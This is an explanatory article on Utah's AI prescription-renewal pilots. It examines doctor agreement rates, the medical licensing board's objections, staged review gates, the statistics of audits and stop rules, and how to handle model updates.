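Counting by group is an improvement, because blood thinners could otherwise have qualified for automatic renewal on the basis of 250 patients who mostly took cholesterol tablets. How much it helps depends on how broad the groups are. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as the blood thinner apixaban. If the groups follow those classes, 250 renewals, mostly of aspirin, would provide very little evidence about apixaban.

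### Agreement of 91% or 97%

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI proposed renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. At least one doctor found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the proposed renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare.

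The second review could only raise the figure, because the second doctor read only the renewals the first had questioned. Suppose the second doctor had also read the 91% that the first accepted, and had questioned five of the 91. Both doctors would then have accepted 86 renewals in 100, and at least one would have accepted 97, with the same AI. The 91% is the fairer figure to compare with a gate.

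The AI may have been right in some of the other 9%. The second doctors overturned about two thirds of the first doctors' objections, which suggests that doctors often disagree about renewals. The state could learn how often by having two doctors judge the same requests without seeing the AI's answer. If they agreed only 92% of the time, it would be unreasonable to expect the AI to reach 98%.

Doctors judged 69% of the AI's referrals appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious. About nine patients in every 100 therefore waited for a doctor unnecessarily, which is a reasonable tradeoff in a first phase.

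The larger problem is that Doctronic's own doctors judged the renewals, though the state has started an independent review. The doctors also based their decisions on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about something important, they could easily miss it too.

The state's update after three months is more informative about harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its AI and its doctors above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found some weaknesses, which the office thought were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

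Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare, so by then the pilot had tested suggest-only review but not automatic commitment. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the state.

### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. Besides objecting to the lack of consultation, they argued that every renewal is a new decision about the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the medicine still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). A patient who keeps renewing without that reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) also objects to any AI renewal that a doctor does not review at the time.

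The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel it if Doctronic failed to meet safety benchmarks. The state also invited the board to examine the results. This is a good defence of phase one, but the board objected to ending the advance review of each renewal, and the purpose of phase one is to decide whether to do that.

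The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued two weeks later, responds to the clinical objection. It concedes that Surescripts records only what pharmacies dispensed. A hospital's discharge summary may show that a doctor stopped a drug that still looks active in that record. The invented ramipril patient has exactly this problem, and ramipril is on Doctronic's list.

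The office considered allowing a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's full medical record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. It rejected this requirement, which would have shut out many people without a regular doctor, a group that includes about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic offer both record retrieval and the appointment, and note why patients decline. The memo's defence is that humans also approve renewals with little information. For example, a pharmacist in Utah can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval or the full record.

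That comparison is fair up to a point, but the memo accepts that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's medicines mainly treat. It also argues that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests. That is hard to reconcile with its request, a few pages later, for kidney tests for patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test for those on the diuretic chlorthalidone.

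The memo also proposed asking about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner, and removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. It has also set up a working group with the licensing board.

### Nolla Health's gate

Nolla, whose AI writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels, met with the board before launching, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. According to HealthDay, prescriptions for the first 100 patients are reviewed before they are issued, those for the next 400 are reviewed weekly after they are issued, and from then on at least 10% are checked each month. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

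The office also sets two conditions for leaving that stage. The AI and the doctors must agree in at least 95% of cases, and the AI must not have missed a single *hard stop*. A hard stop is a fixed condition that must block the AI, such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18. If a serious adverse event occurs, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, pause the automatic service and return to full review, but the office does not list the absence of such events as a condition for leaving the stage.

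The office says the AI must meet these conditions "across hundreds of cases", but the first stage covers only 100 patients. The stage would end with too few cases unless those patients each receive several prescriptions.

Both companies had test results before their agreements with the state. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*), and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports the company's claim that its AI agreed with doctors in over 96% of internal tests. Doctronic's application cited a study, partly by its own founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. But treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a blood thinner, so the study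 cannot replace silent testing on renewals.

A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric medicines under stricter numbers, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has also published.

| Pilot | Review before issue | Full review after issue | Later sampling | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
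| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's 91% would fail both of the other companies' gates, while its 97% would pass Nolla's but not Legion's. Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure but sets no minimum, so the state could choose both which figure to use and the pass mark after seeing the results. It would be better to set both beforehand.

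### What passing a gate proves

Suppose a gate requires that no patient has a serious adverse event. If the true event rate is p, the chance that n patients all avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, roughly 3/n for large n. The last column applies this bound to the invented clinic's 12,000 requests a year.

| Cases without a serious event | Highest plausible rate | Serious events a year at that rate |
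|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 350 |
| 250 | 1.2% | about 140 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 36 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 12 |

The true rate is probably far below these limits, but the clean record alone is not enough to establish that. If one in 20 of the clinic's errors caused serious harm, the rate would be 0.1%, or one patient a month. At that rate, the AI would still have a 78% chance of handling 250 requests without a serious event. A clean record in Nolla's first 100 patients would be reassuring mostly because doctors already knew before the pilot that acne creams seldom cause serious harm.

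The clinic receives 3,000 requests in three months, but it cannot use them all as evidence about one drug. If 40 a month are for ramipril, collecting 3,000 ramipril requests will take more than six years. Harm also takes time to appear. A patient with a 90-day supply may fall ill in the third month, after the company has passed its gate, and may never tell it. Doctronic has to report the adverse outcomes it learns of, which may be only some of them.

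Agreement rates are uncertain too. If doctors agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If the AI must reach 95% agreement on 100 cases to pass, one with a true rate of 93% would pass about 29% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% would fail about 8% of the time. If a company whose AI fails may try again on the next 100 cases, the AI with a true rate of 93% has a 64% chance of passing within three attempts.

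Legion's larger samples make for a stricter test. Its first gate allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, which is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 96%. The second allows nine in 1,000, which puts the true rate above roughly 98%. Most of the evidence is therefore collected after the AI has started sending prescriptions by itself.

An AI can also match doctors' decisions most of the time by approving everything. If 97% of requests deserve approval, it will agree with a perfect doctor 97% of the time while catching none of the dangerous ones. Doctronic's agreement sensibly requires separate figures for approvals and refusals. Nolla's rule on hard stops serves a similar purpose, but its usefulness depends on how many patients have a hard stop. If five of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the AI blocks all five, it could still plausibly miss 45% of pregnant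 patients.

Invented patients are a better test of hard stops, because a company can run thousands through the system in a day and knows the right answer for each in advance. The test won't show how often real patients fail to mention a pregnancy or don't yet know they are pregnant.

Small gates are good at detecting high rates of serious harm. An AI that seriously harmed 5% of patients would have less than a 1% chance of treating 100 patients without seriously harming any of them. Passing a small gate therefore justifies a limited next stage, such as Nolla's 400 patients, but not unlimited growth.

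### Audits and outcomes after the last gate

A sampling audit seldom finds rare errors, as with the mammograms in Córdoba. If the clinic audits 10% of its 1,000 monthly decisions, and one type of error affects one decision in 1,000, a month's sample has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of containing it. The clinic would need 30 months of audits to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

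Targeted audits find more errors than random ones for the same effort. In the routing example, the prescriber handles the 100 riskiest requests, and the AI commits 200 with a 3% chance of error each and 700 with a 0.5% chance each. If an auditor reads 100 of the riskier 200, she should find about three errors, whereas 100 chosen at random from all 900 should contain about one. She could also audit requests for patients recently in hospital, new patients with few records, and drugs the clinic has just added.

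But the clinic still needs the random audit, because only that audit can reveal errors nobody thought to look for. It also gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. The auditor should report the results of the two audits separately, because averaging them would make the service look worse than it is.

Nolla's last stage combines the two methods. Doctors review a random sample as well as every reported adverse event or disagreement. Doctronic's last stage adds a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI referred to doctors. This analysis may help the company reduce unnecessary referrals, but it won't find wrongful approvals, because it covers only cases the AI didn't approve.

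Audits check only whether a decision looked right on the record, so the clinic also has to track what happened to patients. It could count hospital admissions and pharmacists' queries, and message patients a few weeks later to ask whether anyone has told them to stop the medicine. Their answers might finally reveal the ramipril error.

The clinic should begin measuring outcomes before automatic commitment starts, to have a baseline for later results. Utah promised to track adherence, safety, access and cost, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). But three months in, the state had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. If it collects nothing comparable in phase one, it will struggle to tell whether automatic renewal helped.

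### Stopping and undoing

A *stop rule* specifies in advance which results will suspend automatic commitment. Without one, a manager with a long queue can always dismiss last month's errors as bad luck. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but that power isn't a stop rule because it isn't tied to specific results.

Nolla's rule, which pauses the service after one severe event, suits acne creams. It would work badly for a large service that renews blood thinners, because some patients bleed even on the right drug at the right dose. The rule would pause that service much of the time, however good its AI was. Such a service needs a rule based on how many bleeds doctors would expect among similar patients, with an immediate stop for any harm that traces back to a wrong decision.

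The clinic could add a rule for less serious errors. Suppose it expects 1% of automatic decisions to be wrong, audits 100 at random each month and stops automatic commitment if it finds four or more errors. It would stop needlessly in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 5%, the clinic would have a 74% chance of stopping in the first month.

Stopping automatic commitment doesn't help patients who already have the wrong medicine. If a 10% audit finds one error, there are probably about nine more like it among the decisions nobody read. Staff need to search the log for every case with the same cause, contact the patients in most danger first, and cancel what the pharmacy hasn't yet dispensed. If they can't identify the cause, they may have to reread every decision since the last clean audit. To make this possible, the log must record the threshold in force at the time of each decision,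 along with the proposal and model version. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point.

Like the off switch described earlier, a stop rule needs doctors ready to take over. If a company handles 10,000 prescriptions a month and two doctors must approve each one, reviews of one minute per doctor would take more than 330 hours a month. The company should keep some doctors on call and return to suggest-only mode one day a month to keep them in practice and test whether the switch works.

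### When the system changes

All this evidence is about a particular version of the AI. TechTarget reports a warning from Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, that once an organisation has adopted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start.

Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors had found many referrals overly cautious. If the AI approved exactly those cases, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. But the 91% agreement was measured on the original approvals, and a retuned AI might also approve some cases it was right to refer. The company also hopes to add more drugs.

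The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve amendments to Doctronic's proposal in writing. But the proposal already provides for regularly updating the AI's safety settings and training it on clinical outcomes. The 250 prescriptions required to pass a gate could therefore come from several versions of the system.

A clinic can test a new version with little staff time. It first replays old requests with known answers, including those where earlier audits found errors. It then runs the new version alongside the old one without acting on the new version's decisions. If the two differ on 30 of the month's 1,000 requests, a prescriber can read those 30 in half an hour. This comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make, so the ordinary audits have to continue.

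How far back the service should then go depends on the change. If the clinic only moves the threshold, the model's proposals stay the same, and the prescriber can limit manual approval to the newly eligible requests until enough have gone well. A new model should start in suggest-only and pass the gates again, even if the supplier sells it under the same name. Restarting the count after every small correction would discourage suppliers from fixing faults, so the clinic should agree with its supplier beforehand how many changed decisions trigger a restart. The contract should also forbid the supplier from updating the model without telling the clinic.
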